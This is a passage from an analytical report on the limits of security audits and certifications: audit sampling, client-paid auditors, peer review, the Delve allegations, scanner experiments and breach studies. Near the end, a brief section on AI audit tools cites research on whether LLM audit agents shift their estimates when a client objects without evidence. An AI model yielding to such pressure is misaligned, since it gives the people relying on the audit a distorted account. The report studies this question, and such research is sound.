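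| Items sampled | Limit if all are clean, 10% risk | Limit if all are clean, 5% risk | Chance of drawing at least one of 10 improper changes among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.8% | 11.3% | 2.5% |
| 60 | 3.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 3.0% | 9.6% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 40% |

If one change in a list of 10,000 is improper, a random sample of 25 has a 0.25 per cent chance of including it. The auditor would need to check 9,500 changes to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

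### Accounting errors and intruders

Rates suit financial audits because auditors want to know whether the accounts as a whole are about right, and a small share of faulty entries usually changes the totals only a little. Errors in the accounts are also usually rarer than deviations from the controls, because many deviations do no harm. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard from the PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, gives the example of a payment that shows no evidence of approval but may have been properly authorised and recorded.

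An intruder needs only one improper account and does not choose it at random. Someone who has taken over an ordinary employee's account can often search the company's directory for accounts with excessive rights, then target the most useful one. A control that works 99.9 per cent of the time is excellent by accounting standards, but in this example it leaves ten improper changes out of 10,000 that an intruder could exploit.

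Financial auditors can partly make up for the limits of sampling. Under the PCAOB standard, they should individually examine any item too important to leave to a sample, such as a very large payment. A security auditor could similarly check every administrator account. Financial auditors should also consider the cause of a deviation, including whether it was deliberate, as well as counting deviations.

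This works best when the dangerous items are easy to recognise. A large payment stands out in financial records, but the user account most useful to an intruder may look harmless. It could be a forgotten test account whose password also opens a more important system.

### Accounts and routes missing from the list

Checking 2,600 items will not reveal an improper account that is missing from the list. The same problem arises in financial audits. According to the PCAOB standard, an auditor cannot discover omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and has to sample from a source that includes them. For example, the auditor can look at later payments to find purchases that a company did not record.

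Using payroll to find leavers applies the same idea. But payroll does not include software accounts, accounts an intruder created, or an unrecorded remote connection that a supplier installed years ago. No sample from the payroll list can include these, however large it is, and the upper limit on the deviation rate applies only to items on the list. An auditor could ask for a network scan to look for unrecorded machines, but the scan would cover only the addresses that someone thought to include.

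### Audit time under ISO 27001

Rules also govern how many days auditors spend on an ISO 27001 audit. Certification bodies must calculate the time using the method in Annex C of ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024, according to the *Management System Checklist (for ISMS certification)* (2025) from HKAS, Hong Kong's accreditation body. The calculation starts from the number of people who work under the organisation's control within the scope of the certification. That number includes freelancers, and the calculation no longer takes the number of sites into account, according to *New Requirements of ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024*, a guide from the security consultancy usd.

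*Question 48.5* (2024), submitted to European Accreditation, an association of accreditation bodies, concerns a company with 150 full-time staff, 50 at each of three sites. The questioner calculated that the initial audit would take 13 days, or 30 if the certifier calculated the time for each site separately. European Accreditation replied that the standard applies and did not dispute either figure.

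Auditors spend only part of that time examining the company. Brand Compliance, a Dutch certification body, gives five days for an organisation of up to ten people and says that 30 per cent of the time goes on tasks such as planning the audit and writing the report. If the same split holds for the company of 150, about nine days remain for the examination. If all 93 controls in Annex A apply, the auditors must check about ten a day, before spending any time on the standard's main clauses. According to Schellman's *6 Factors That Can Affect Your ISO 27001 Timeline* (2022), each later surveillance audit takes about a third of the initial time, which would be a little over four days here.

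The certifier can adjust the total audit time, and Schellman lists the criticality of the information and the organisation's risk situation among the reasons for doing so. Where many people do identical work, the certifier can also reduce their headcount to as little as its square root. In European Accreditation's *Question 48.6 Audit time determination to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* (2024), 49 technicians count as 7. European Accreditation advises keeping such large reductions to simple, repetitive work that has little effect on the management system.

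The reduction makes sense for an auditor, who learns little from asking 49 people the same questions when they all follow one procedure. But an intruder can try to deceive any of the 49 and needs only one of them to make a mistake.

Headcount is a fair guide to how long a management system takes to examine, but not to how much a foreign government wants what the company has. A missile designer and a payroll bureau that each have 150 staff start from the same number of audit days, though the certifier may add some for the missile designer's risks. Even if the certifier doubled the time, the audit would be tiny compared with an OC4 operation, which RAND assumes takes a hundred people a year. The auditor does have an advantage over the attacker, because staff answer questions and open doors.

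The client may also withhold records it considers too sensitive. According to the HKAS checklist, the certification body must ask about such records beforehand and decide whether it can audit the system adequately without them. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the client arranges access.

### Testing every item with software

Defenders of these audits can reply that sampling is becoming unnecessary. Software can connect to a company's cloud services and check every account's settings against a rule each day. The FRC found that sampling was still prevalent among financial auditors despite new tools for analysing data, but a company that wants to check all 10,000 of its access changes can do so.

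Checking the full list removes sampling error for the items that the software reads. If all ten improper changes lack an approval, the check finds all ten. It also improves security, whether or not it improves the audit, because it finds the changes sooner. An auditor may discover an unapproved change months later, while software can report it the next day, before an opportunistic criminal has come across the account.

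The PCAOB calls the remaining problem nonsampling risk. Auditors can apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss an error because they chose the wrong procedure. Suppose four of the ten improper changes have no approval, and an intruder approved the other six from a manager's stolen session. The software reports the four and passes the six, because each of those has an approval from the right manager. Checking every hour would not change the result. To catch the six, someone would need a different test, such as whether the approval came from a device the manager normally uses.

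Incomplete lists are still a problem, because the software reads only the systems someone has connected to it. If nobody recorded the supplier's old remote connection, probably nobody connected it to the software either.

The PCAOB says auditors can make nonsampling risk negligible through good planning and supervision. That is plausible in accounting, where the ways records go wrong are fairly well known. Doing so is much harder against a state attacker, who has time to look for a route nobody thought to test.

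## Who chooses and pays the auditor

The company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. It usually wants the report soon and without exceptions, but careful testing takes time. An economist would expect this to affect both how carefully auditors work and what kind of company seeks an audit.

### How cheap audits can displace careful ones

Suppose two audit firms offer a company a SOC 2 examination. One plans 300 hours of work for $60,000, the other 40 hours for $10,000. (The figures are invented.) If the company's customers ask only whether it has a report, they won't notice what the extra $50,000 buys, and a careful auditor is more likely to find exceptions. So the company takes the cheaper offer, and the careful firm has to cut its hours or lose the next client too.

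The argument fails where customers read the reports. Jeff Cook, an auditor, told the Journal of Accountancy that a report is worthless if a business partner rejects it. The argument also fails where a company wants to learn its own weaknesses and so has a reason to pay someone to look for them. But a breach often hurts the customers more than the company that chose the auditor. Anderson and Moore note in a survey of the economics of information security that systems are especially prone to fail when the people guarding them don't bear the loss.

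According to the Journal of Accountancy, dozens of software vendors now sell tools for SOC 2, and some promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours. Most cannot sign a report because they aren't CPA firms, so some refer customers to networks of accounting firms, often small ones. Marketing for these referrals sometimes mentions thousands of reports a year. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman said that any five reports of one kind are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo".

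An auditor who relies on referrals has a reason to please the referrer as well as the client. The New York State Education Department's *Peer Review Oversight Committee Meeting Agenda* (2026) reproduces a letter in which the audit firm Linford & Co complains of "audit mills" that depend on software vendors for clients and so have a financial reason not to fault the evidence the vendors' software produces. In the letter's example, the software marks a control as passing because multi-factor authentication is switched on, and the auditor signs off without checking whether it covers every user. The AICPA's ethics staff share some of this concern. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* warns that an arrangement can threaten an auditor's independence if it limits the auditor's freedom to set the scope and timing, obtain evidence or report deficiencies.

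Linford & Co and Schellman sell more expensive audits than the firms they criticise, so they gain if buyers believe their criticism. A fast audit can still be careful, because a tool that collects settings directly from a client's systems saves hours of handling screenshots. Accounting Today's *SOC 2 reports reimagined* argues that SOC 2 audits will keep getting easier, faster and cheaper, and that auditors who avoid the new tools miss a chance to add value. The quality of a faster audit depends on whether the auditor spends any of the time saved on judging the evidence.

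### When an audit reduces risk

A careful audit may still leave everyone as exposed as before. *Security Audits Revisited* (Böhme 2012) uses game theory to work out when audits help. It models firms whose security is interdependent, for example because an intruder who gets into one can move on to another. The model has three parameters: how efficiently security spending reduces a firm's own risk, how strongly the firms' risks are linked, and how thorough the audit is.

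When risks are linked, a firm tends to spend too little on security, because some of the benefit goes to others. An audit can correct this if it makes the firm prove that it has reached a higher level of security than it would otherwise have chosen. Böhme concludes that basic audits are hardly ever useful and that how thorough an audit should be depends on the situation.

A simpler invented example shows the difference between reducing risk and only signalling. A breach would cost a supplier $10 million and its customers $40 million. The supplier could spend $3 million to cut the chance of a breach from 20 to 5 per cent. On average this would save the customers $6 million but the supplier only $1.5 million, so the supplier doesn't spend the money.

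Now its customers demand an audit. If the auditor passes only suppliers that have spent the $3 million, and passing brings in enough new business to cover the fee and the missing $1.5 million, the supplier spends the money and the risk falls. If the auditor passes everyone, the supplier buys the report, wins the business and leaves the chance of a breach at 20 per cent. If the supplier had already spent the $3 million for its own reasons, a strict audit doesn't reduce the risk, but it gives customers accurate information that helps them choose a supplier.

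The benefit also extends only to the level of security the audit requires. If a supplier can pass with only a one-time code at sign-in, the audit gives it no reason to buy the hardware protection that RAND calls for against state operations.

Certified systems have also had flaws in banking, where fraud costs somebody money. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) traces most of the industry's security certification standards to the Ware Report, a 1970 report by a US Defense Department task force on protecting classified information. In his summary of the article on Light Blue Touchpaper, Murdoch attributes the late discovery of flaws in certified banking systems to a failure to follow the Ware Report's recommendations. The incentives also differ, because a defence ministry that certifies a system for its own secrets wants a faulty system to fail the evaluation,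 while a company that buys a certificate to satisfy its customers would usually rather pass.

### Edelman's test with website seals

A lax certifier may also attract the wrong applicants, because a dishonest website gains more from a seal of approval than a site that visitors already trust. Economists call this adverse selection, in which the people most eager to accept an offer are those the other side least wants, as when people who expect to fall ill buy the most health insurance. Edelman (2006) adds that a certifier has little reason to enforce strict rules if it earns a fee for each certificate and nothing for turning an applicant away.

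Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* tested this on TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of privacy seals for websites. He took more than 500,000 popular sites from a major internet provider's list and looked up their ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that used automated visits to find sites that treated users badly. His *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that 5.4 per cent of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's ratings, against 2.5 per cent of the others.

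A seal was therefore a mild warning sign, though about 95 per cent of the sites that had one were fine. The difference remained when Edelman compared only "complex" commercial sites. He made this comparison because certified sites were more often commercial ones that collect data and offer downloads, which gives them more ways to harm users and might have explained the difference.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that 12 per cent of applicants on average failed to earn certification and that every certified site first had to change its policies, practices or pages. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's figures, because a site can improve its privacy policy and still mistreat its visitors. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, so he wasn't a disinterested judge of its ratings.

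The study supports the economic argument better than it supports any estimate for SOC 2 or ISO 27001. Sites chose whether to apply for a TRUSTe seal, and some intended to deceive the people who saw it. Most companies with a SOC 2 report got it because customers demanded one, and if nearly every supplier has to apply, bad suppliers can't be much more common among applicants than among suppliers in general. SiteAdvisor also measured how a site treated its visitors, not whether an intruder could break into it, and an honest company can still be easy to hack.

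### Licensing and peer review

The accounting profession has several checks on bad auditors. A state can take away a CPA's licence, and losing it would cost far more than the fee for any one report. States rely heavily on peer review to decide whose work needs attention. In a peer review, accountants from an unaffiliated firm examine a sample of an audit firm's engagements. New York requires every firm that performs such engagements to undergo a peer review every three years to renew its registration.

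About 17,700 firms nationwide are enrolled in peer review, according to the AICPA's *Annual Report on Oversight* (2025). In a "system review", the kind for firms that do audits and similar examinations, the reviewer assesses the firm's quality controls and looks at selected engagements. Between 2022 and 2024, 82 per cent of firms passed these reviews, 12 per cent passed with deficiencies and 6 per cent failed.

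Reviewers call an engagement "nonconforming" if it departs from professional standards in a way that would matter to a reasonable reader. The AICPA counts all kinds of SOC engagements together.

| Year | SOC engagements reviewed | Nonconforming | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 214 | 15 | 7% |
| 2023 | 236 | 37 | 16% |
| 2024 | 216 | 41 | 19% |

Reviewers don't pick engagements at random from the whole market, so these figures aren't failure rates for SOC reports in general. The rise could mean worse audits or more alert reviewers. The numbers are also small compared with the thousands of reports a year that some vendors' marketing suggests. An engagement can be nonconforming because the auditor did poor work, even if the client is secure, so the figures don't show how many clients were insecure.

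Peer reviewers also miss some nonconforming engagements. The AICPA has experts re-examine some engagements that peer reviewers have already seen, mostly audits of employee benefit plans and of organisations that receive government money. Peer reviewers had caught 40 per cent of the engagements that the experts judged nonconforming in 2015, and 80 per cent in 2019. In the incomplete results for 2024, the experts found 20 nonconforming engagements out of 75, and the peer reviewers had caught 12 of those 20, or 60 per cent. If reviewers of SOC work also caught only 60 per cent, the 19 per cent nonconformity rate they found in 2024 would imply a true rate of about 32 per cent among the engagements they examined. That is a rough guess, since nobody has published a catch rate for SOC work.

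Audit firms also choose their own reviewers, much as companies choose their own auditors. AICPA guidance (2026) covers what a firm should ask when selecting one. Outside inspectors have sometimes been harsher than peer reviewers on other kinds of audit, but SOC 2 has no equivalent public inspector. *Be prepared*, an article on peer review, says that in 2015 the US Department of Labor found a higher share of bad benefit-plan audits than peer reviewers had, and that the AICPA agreed after drawing its own sample. The PCAOB, which also inspects auditors of brokerage firms, faulted 66 per cent of the brokerage audits it picked in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

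State boards can act on peer review findings. A draft annual report in a New York State Education Department agenda records 31 referrals for professional discipline in 2025 for serious breaches of the peer review rules. The draft also shows that oversight can be patchy. For a time, the AICPA's database listed firms expelled from the programme only as "Not Enrolled", and the AICPA couldn't give the committee a full list of firms to compare with the state's register.

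In 2026 the AICPA tightened its approach to SOC 2. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* says that reviewers often need to look at more than one SOC 2 file. If timelines look unreasonable or there are other warning signs, the reviewer may pull about five engagements under different partners and compare their risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. If these are identical because the firm didn't tailor its work to each client, the engagements are nonconforming. The AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026) also treats the hours spent on SOC 2 engagements as a risk factor. From June, AICPA staff planned to contact reviewers early when a firm due for review does SOC 2 work. These checks are well aimed at template reports, but reviews are three years apart, so it will take time to learn what the checks catch.

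### Accreditation and liability

Accreditation plays part of the role for ISO 27001 that peer review plays for SOC 2. The accreditation body can suspend a certifier that breaks the rules, which forbid certifying a management system after advising the client on it. The client still chooses the certifier and can choose one that isn't accredited. Figures like the AICPA's on how often accreditors identify bad ISO 27001 audits are hard to find.

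Liability could make careless auditing expensive. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, told the Journal of Accountancy that a CPA can be held liable for false claims that someone else makes on the CPA's behalf. An auditor whose referral partner promises a clean report may therefore be at legal risk.

But a customer who sues over a breach has to know that the breach happened and show that the auditor's carelessness contributed to it. Ransomware victims learn of the breach when the gang demands money, but the victim of a spy who quietly copies files may never find out, so liability is probably weakest for the attacks that state intelligence services prefer. An auditor who followed the standards may also have done nothing wrong, however bad the breach.

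### The accusations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous writer using the name "DeepDelver" accused Delve, a US startup that sold compliance software, of running a fraud. Delve was valued at $300 million and backed by the startup investor Y Combinator. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the writer alleged that Delve generated identical audit reports, fabricated evidence of security controls and sent the certification work to unaccredited firms overseas.

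In *Delve*, DeepDelver writes as one of a group of customers who found that they could become "compliant" with very little work, mostly by saving forms that Delve had already filled in. DeepDelver relies on leaked draft reports. According to *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by Captain Compliance, another vendor in the same business, DeepDelver's analysis found that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, with the auditor's conclusions written before clients had described their company. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds the claims that the conclusions were written before the periods they covered had ended, and that controls were counted as effective even though evidence on access reviews, logging or incident response tests was missing.

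Delve denied this. According to IANS Research, Delve said that it issues no reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and that what the writer called pre-filled evidence was standard templates.

The template defence explains some of the similarity, because every SOC 2 report covers the same criteria and the AICPA publishes model wording. The leaked documents were drafts, which an auditor might have corrected before signing. But templates can't explain a test result written before the test, or minutes of a board meeting that never took place. If the accusation is accurate on those points, the auditors who signed broke the standards, whoever prepared the drafts.

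Much of what has happened since shows damage to Delve's reputation but doesn't establish whether the claims against it are true. Inc. names three customers, Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x, that announced moves to rival platforms. *Delve sotto accusa per 'fake compliance'* (2026), in the minor Italian outlet Blasting News, reports that Insight Partners, which led Delve's $32 million funding round, took down an article praising the company. Captain Compliance reports that Delve has left Y Combinator. Any of these companies might have wanted to distance itself from a scandal even if the claims were false.

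The AICPA says on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. It promises action against members if the auditors involved broke professional standards, skipped peer review or lacked a licence, and says it refers unlicensed firms to state regulators. The notice contains no findings. In Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, lawyers write that they suspect such practices are not the norm, but that there is no way to tell how widespread they are.

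A leak and unhappy customers made the affair public. If the claims are true, hundreds of companies may have been showing these reports to buyers, and the safeguards did not stop them in time.

### A dishonest audit and an honest one

An auditor who writes the conclusions before seeing the evidence will produce the same report whether or not the controls exist, so readers learn nothing from it. Such reports also make honest ones less useful to anyone who can't tell them apart. Suppose honest auditors pass 90 per cent of well-run companies and 30 per cent of careless ones. If a fifth of auditors pass everybody, the pass rates rise to 92 and 44 per cent, so a pass is still evidence that a company is well run, but much weaker evidence.

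Better peer review, or a different way of paying auditors (which researchers have tried in a field experiment), could bring those shares back towards 90 and 30. Neither would help an outsider identify the companies that can withstand a state attacker. An honest auditor can give clean opinions to two well-run companies even if only one has protected itself against stolen session tokens.

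## Experiments on auditors, certifiers and standards

The evidence for the weaknesses described so far comes mostly from the standards' wording, arithmetic and economic theory. An experiment can check for them directly if the researchers know the true condition of what was audited and can compare it with the auditor's verdict. Such experiments are rare, and the best ones concern payment card security, US government and industry rules, and pollution, not SOC 2 or ISO 27001.

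### A web shop with planted flaws

PCI DSS, the card networks' standard, requires online shops to pass a quarterly scan, in which a vendor's software probes the shop's server over the internet. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) tested these vendors on a realistic shop built with 35 deliberate flaws. Six concerned how the shop stored card details and passwords, which nobody can check from outside. PCI rules required a shop to fix 26 of the other 29 before a vendor could certify it.

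The researchers ordered scans from six vendors, four of them approved by the PCI council. After each scan they fixed only what the vendor required, then ordered another, until the shop passed.

| Vendor | Approved | Price | Flaws detected, of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed | Of those, detected but not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 | 3 |
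| 1 and 4 | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 | 7 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 | 4 |

Vendors 1 and 4 share a row because vendor 4 uses vendor 1's scanning system, at a sixth of the price.

All six vendors passed the shop while it still had serious flaws. Even vendor 2, the strictest, passed it with seven, all of which the rules required the shop to fix. Two of the seven allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. These two were in the login pages for customers and for the shop's administrator, and no vendor detected either.

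Part of the explanation is that these flaws are hard to find from outside. The vendors' software did scan the shop, sending it between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests. The researchers also tried four general-purpose web scanners on the seven flaws that vendor 2 had missed, and together they found two.

That doesn't explain the flaws that vendors detected and let pass. (Except for vendor 2, each number in the last column includes two flaws that the rules allow a shop to keep.) All six vendors noticed that the shop's database accepted connections from the internet, which should mean automatic failure, but only vendors 2 and 5 demanded a fix. Rahaman and colleagues suggest that vendors are lenient because a strict one may lose customers who grow tired of failing.

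They then tested 1,203 real websites that take card payments. To avoid disrupting the sites, they ran only 17 of the tests, using a tool they had written to send very few requests. They found that 1,031 sites, or 86 per cent, had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification, and that 43 per cent had two or more.

The flaws counted in the 86 per cent vary widely in severity. The most common, on 63 per cent of sites, was loading scripts from other companies without checking whether anyone had altered them, which helps only an attacker who can tamper with the script. Fewer sites had flaws that are easier to exploit: 14 per cent let visitors send sensitive information unencrypted, and 5 per cent exposed their database to the internet. Because banks require a scan, the researchers assumed that most of these sites had passed one, but they did not check, and some banks may not have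 asked for the reports.

A SOC 2 or ISO 27001 auditor does much more than scan a server from outside. Such an audit is closer to the assessor visits that PCI DSS requires of large merchants, which the experiment did not cover. The experiment does show that a certifier can pass a system with flaws that an individual hacker could exploit, even under a standard that specifically requires their removal.

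### Problems that remain under perfect compliance

A standard can itself have flaws that better scanning would not fix. In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues asked what could still go wrong if an organisation followed a standard to the letter. They examined three US standards: IRS Publication 1075, which sets rules for other agencies that hold federal tax data; PCI DSS; and NERC CIP 007-6, one of the security standards for the North American power grid.

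Six researchers, with an average of 14 years' experience in security, divided up the standards and read them line by line. They dropped any problem the readers did not all agree on and rated the remaining 148 by probability and severity. They then asked four outside experts to judge 49 of these. An expert "confirmed" a problem if they had seen it or its consequences in practice, and called it "plausible" if they had not but thought it could occur elsewhere.

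| Standard | Controls | Problems found | High or extremely high risk | Judged by experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 | 309 | 81 | 15 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| PCI DSS | 851 | 46 | 8 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| NERC CIP 007-6 | 79 | 21 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

Some of the problems were gaps in what a standard covered. The version of PCI DSS studied required security only in the part of the network that held card data, so a company could pass with no security anywhere else, leaving an intruder a place to start. The PCI council had already changed this in its draft of the next version. Other rules gave companies a reason to do less. Under PCI DSS, assessors made certain extra checks only if a company had automated monitoring for unauthorised wireless devices, so a company could avoid failing those checks by not having the monitoring.

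One problem with the grid standard bears directly on state attackers. The standard required operators to keep 90 days of system logs, but Stevens and colleagues point out that advanced intruders can stay in a network for years before anyone notices. An operator who discovered an intruder after two years could have followed the rule exactly and still have no record of how the intruder got in. This was the only problem in the standard that the expert confirmed. He explained that most of the devices involved can store only limited logs, and that operators avoid adding a separate machine to collect them because it would be another target for attackers and another possible source of fines.

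The total of 36 confirmed out of 49 is less reliable than it looks, because the researchers deliberately gave the experts more of the high-risk problems, and all but one of the confirmations came from three experts on two of the standards. The grid expert, who had helped write many of the grid standards, said he found it hard to judge this standard alone because others in the series cover some of its gaps. Nobody in the study attempted an attack, so the results are experts' opinions about the text of the standards.

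Organisations also do more than a standard requires. The two experts on the tax rules, who work for New York City's cyber defence agency, rejected one problem because the city always encrypts complete tax records, even though the rules do not require it. In a follow-up, *Above and Beyond*, Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022) studied the measures organisations add to fill such gaps.

All four experts had seen auditors use these documents as line-by-line checklists. Under SOC 2, each company names its own controls, so the same exercise would have to start from one company's list, and its results would not apply to other companies.

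### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Neither study could separate an auditor's ability from their incentives, but a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat changed the incentives. Highly polluting plants there must submit a yearly report from an auditor they choose and pay. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the two-year trial, conducted with the state's pollution regulator on 473 such plants.

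The 240 plants in the control group carried on as before. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the other 233 and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund. The fee averaged 45,000 rupees (about $900), which covered the cost of doing the work properly. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' earned more.

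The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some control plants, without telling the auditors. The colleges found about 56 per cent of readings within the legal limit, while the auditors had reported about 84 per cent. For soot and dust from boilers, the auditors reported 73 per cent of plants just under the limit, while the colleges found 19 per cent in that range. Control plants paid their auditors an average of 24,000 rupees, well below the estimated cost of an honest audit, so some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

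Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at once, and even within the same firm, reports differed between the groups. The improvement therefore came mainly from the terms of the job rather than from better auditors. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the control group, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

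These figures give a rough estimate of how strong a favourable report was as evidence, assuming that auditors never reported a reading as over the limit when it was under. Under the old rules, they passed every reading within the limit and about 65 per cent of those above it, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Under the new rules, they passed only about 14 per cent of the readings above the limit, which raises the ratio to about 7.

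Under Gujarat's existing rules, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certification for false reports. The trial is therefore good evidence that such safeguards can fail when the client chooses and pays the auditor. It can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together.

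Applying the result to security audits is an inference, and Duflo and colleagues caution that it may not hold in other sectors. SOC 2 auditors can lose their professional licences, and nobody has measured how often they report falsely. The regulator in Gujarat could also cut off a plant's electricity, and had done so to some, so plants had a strong reason to reduce pollution once the reports became accurate. Customers who read a SOC 2 report can only take their business elsewhere.

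The second reading is the hardest part to copy in security audits. A college can measure the smoke from the same boiler ten days later and compare the two numbers. A second security auditor could similarly check whether managers reviewed the access list in March, and paying auditors for accuracy on such questions would probably make SOC 2 reports more truthful. But no instrument measures whether a company would withstand an intelligence service, so the first auditor's opinion on that question couldn't be checked against a second measurement.

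### Trials of AI tools that do audit work

A search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no experiment on human SOC 2 or ISO 27001 auditors. *Assessor Experiences in CMMC Level 2 Certification Assessments* (2026) studies people who do similar work, assessing US defence contractors, but it is qualitative rather than experimental.

Researchers have begun to test AI on the same tasks. *ReCon* (Negi, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models small enough to run on an ordinary computer, using three organisations' real security policies. For each of the 93 controls in ISO/IEC 27002, which match those in Annex A of ISO 27001, a model had to decide whether the policy covered the control. The researchers compared its answers with those of certified auditors.

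The best model's answers matched the auditors' about 81 per cent of the time. Answering "covered" every time would have scored 61 per cent, because that was the auditors' answer for 169 of the 279 decisions. One weaker model's output included a claim that a policy mentioned data masking, when the words appeared only in the requirement in its instructions. Larger models might do better, but the task would still be limited to documents. The researchers treated the auditors' answers as correct, so the trial could not detect the auditors' mistakes.

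Two other trials are further from a real security audit. *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits* (2026) tested a group of AI agents on a case study from Germany's federal information security office, which has its own security standard. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) examines whether AI agents in financial audits change an estimate when the client objects without offering new evidence. This matters for any auditor paid by the client, but the researchers measured only how far the estimate moved, not whether it was right.

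### The attackers in these studies

None of the three main studies used an attacker as capable as a state. The web shop faced automated scans, Stevens and colleagues examined documents, and the auditors in Gujarat measured smoke and waste water. A state team can exploit any flaw that an amateur can, so the studies set a minimum for what certification leaves open to a state. Better results would not have set a maximum, because even if every vendor had found all 29 flaws, a state could still have broken into the shop through a zero-day or a bribed administrator.

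The two security studies also had no uncertified organisations to compare with. If 86 per cent of shops that had passed a scan had a serious flaw, the figure for shops that had never been scanned could be 87 per cent or 99 per cent. If it were 99 per cent, a certificate would be much stronger evidence of security, at least against attackers who rely on such flaws.

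## Whether certified organisations are breached less often

Breach statistics can include uncertified organisations for comparison, which the experiments on scans and standards lacked. Academics, a certifier and the UK government have each linked breaches or insurance claims to whether an organisation met an external standard. They studied financial audits, hospital record systems, HITRUST and Cyber Essentials, so their results apply to SOC 2 and ISO 27001 only by analogy.

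### What a certificate and its absence can reveal

Holding a certificate and lacking one are separate pieces of evidence, each with its own likelihood ratio. In a hypothetical population of 10,000 companies, 5 per cent could withstand a state attacker. Of those, 99 per cent hold a certificate, compared with 90 per cent of the rest.

| | Certified | Not certified | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could withstand a state attacker | 495 | 5 | 500 |
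| Could not | 8,550 | 950 | 9,500 |
| Share that could | 5.5% | 0.5% | 5% |

The ratio for holding a certificate is 99 divided by 90, or 1.1, so learning that a company has one raises the probability from 5 to about 5.5 per cent. The ratio for lacking one is 1 divided by 10, or 0.1, which lowers the probability to about 0.5 per cent. A missing certificate is much stronger evidence here because few of the capable companies lack one. A customer could therefore reasonably worry about a large software supplier that has no SOC 2 report, but would learn almost nothing from the fact that a competitor has one.

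This depends on nearly all capable organisations having a reason to get certified. A weapons laboratory that sells nothing to other businesses may be very secure and never have needed a SOC 2 report. If only 60 per cent of capable organisations held a certificate, compared with 90 per cent of the others, lacking one would raise the probability that an organisation is capable from 5 to about 17 per cent.

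Nobody has measured these shares, because nobody has a list of the companies that could withstand a state attacker. Breach studies compare how often certified and uncertified organisations are breached. If certified organisations are breached far less often, certificates are probably more common among organisations that are secure, at least against the attackers behind those breaches.

### Size, care and detection

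A simple count of breaches can be badly misleading. Large companies are more likely to be certified, because their customers demand it, and they also attract more attackers. Suppose certified companies have half the breach risk of uncertified companies of the same size, and large companies have ten times the risk of small ones. A large certified company would then still have five times the risk of a small uncertified one, so a simple count could show more breaches among certified companies.

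| | Certified companies | Breaches among them | Uncertified companies | Breaches among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1,800 | 90 (5%) | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| Small | 200 | 1 (0.5%) | 1,800 | 18 (1%) |
| All | 2,000 | 91 (4.6%) | 2,000 | 38 (1.9%) |

In this invented example, the certified companies suffer more than twice as many breaches overall, although they do better in each row. An outsider usually knows roughly how large a company is, so the useful comparison is between companies of similar size.

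Certified companies may also detect more of their breaches, since auditors ask about monitoring. If a certified company suffers 10 intrusions and detects 8, while an uncertified one suffers 20 and detects 4, the safer company reports twice as many.

Selection can instead make certification look more effective than it is. A company that already cares about security is more likely to apply for a voluntary certificate, and it might have had fewer breaches than other companies even without it. Outsiders can still treat the certificate as a sign of better security in that case, but it is a weaker sign once customers require everyone to apply.

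### Audit findings and hacking at listed companies

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law from 2002, requires a listed company's management to state whether its controls over financial reporting are effective, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on the same question. Westland (2018), in *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches*, compared these assessments with public records of security breaches. The study covered 3,398 companies from 2005 to 2015 and found 213 breaches at 184 of them.

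For hacking and malware, the audit findings and fees together explained only 4 to 5 per cent of the variation between cases, and no single finding had a statistically significant relation to hacking. Westland also compared breached and unbreached companies. The percentage whose management called its controls effective was almost the same in both groups, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from about -2 to +2 percentage points. On this evidence, the likelihood ratio of a favourable finding is very close to 1.

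That isn't surprising when nearly every company gets a favourable finding. Auditors gave adverse opinions to 16.9 per cent of companies in 2004, but only about 2 per cent by 2009. Westland suggests that companies either improved their controls or became better at convincing auditors.

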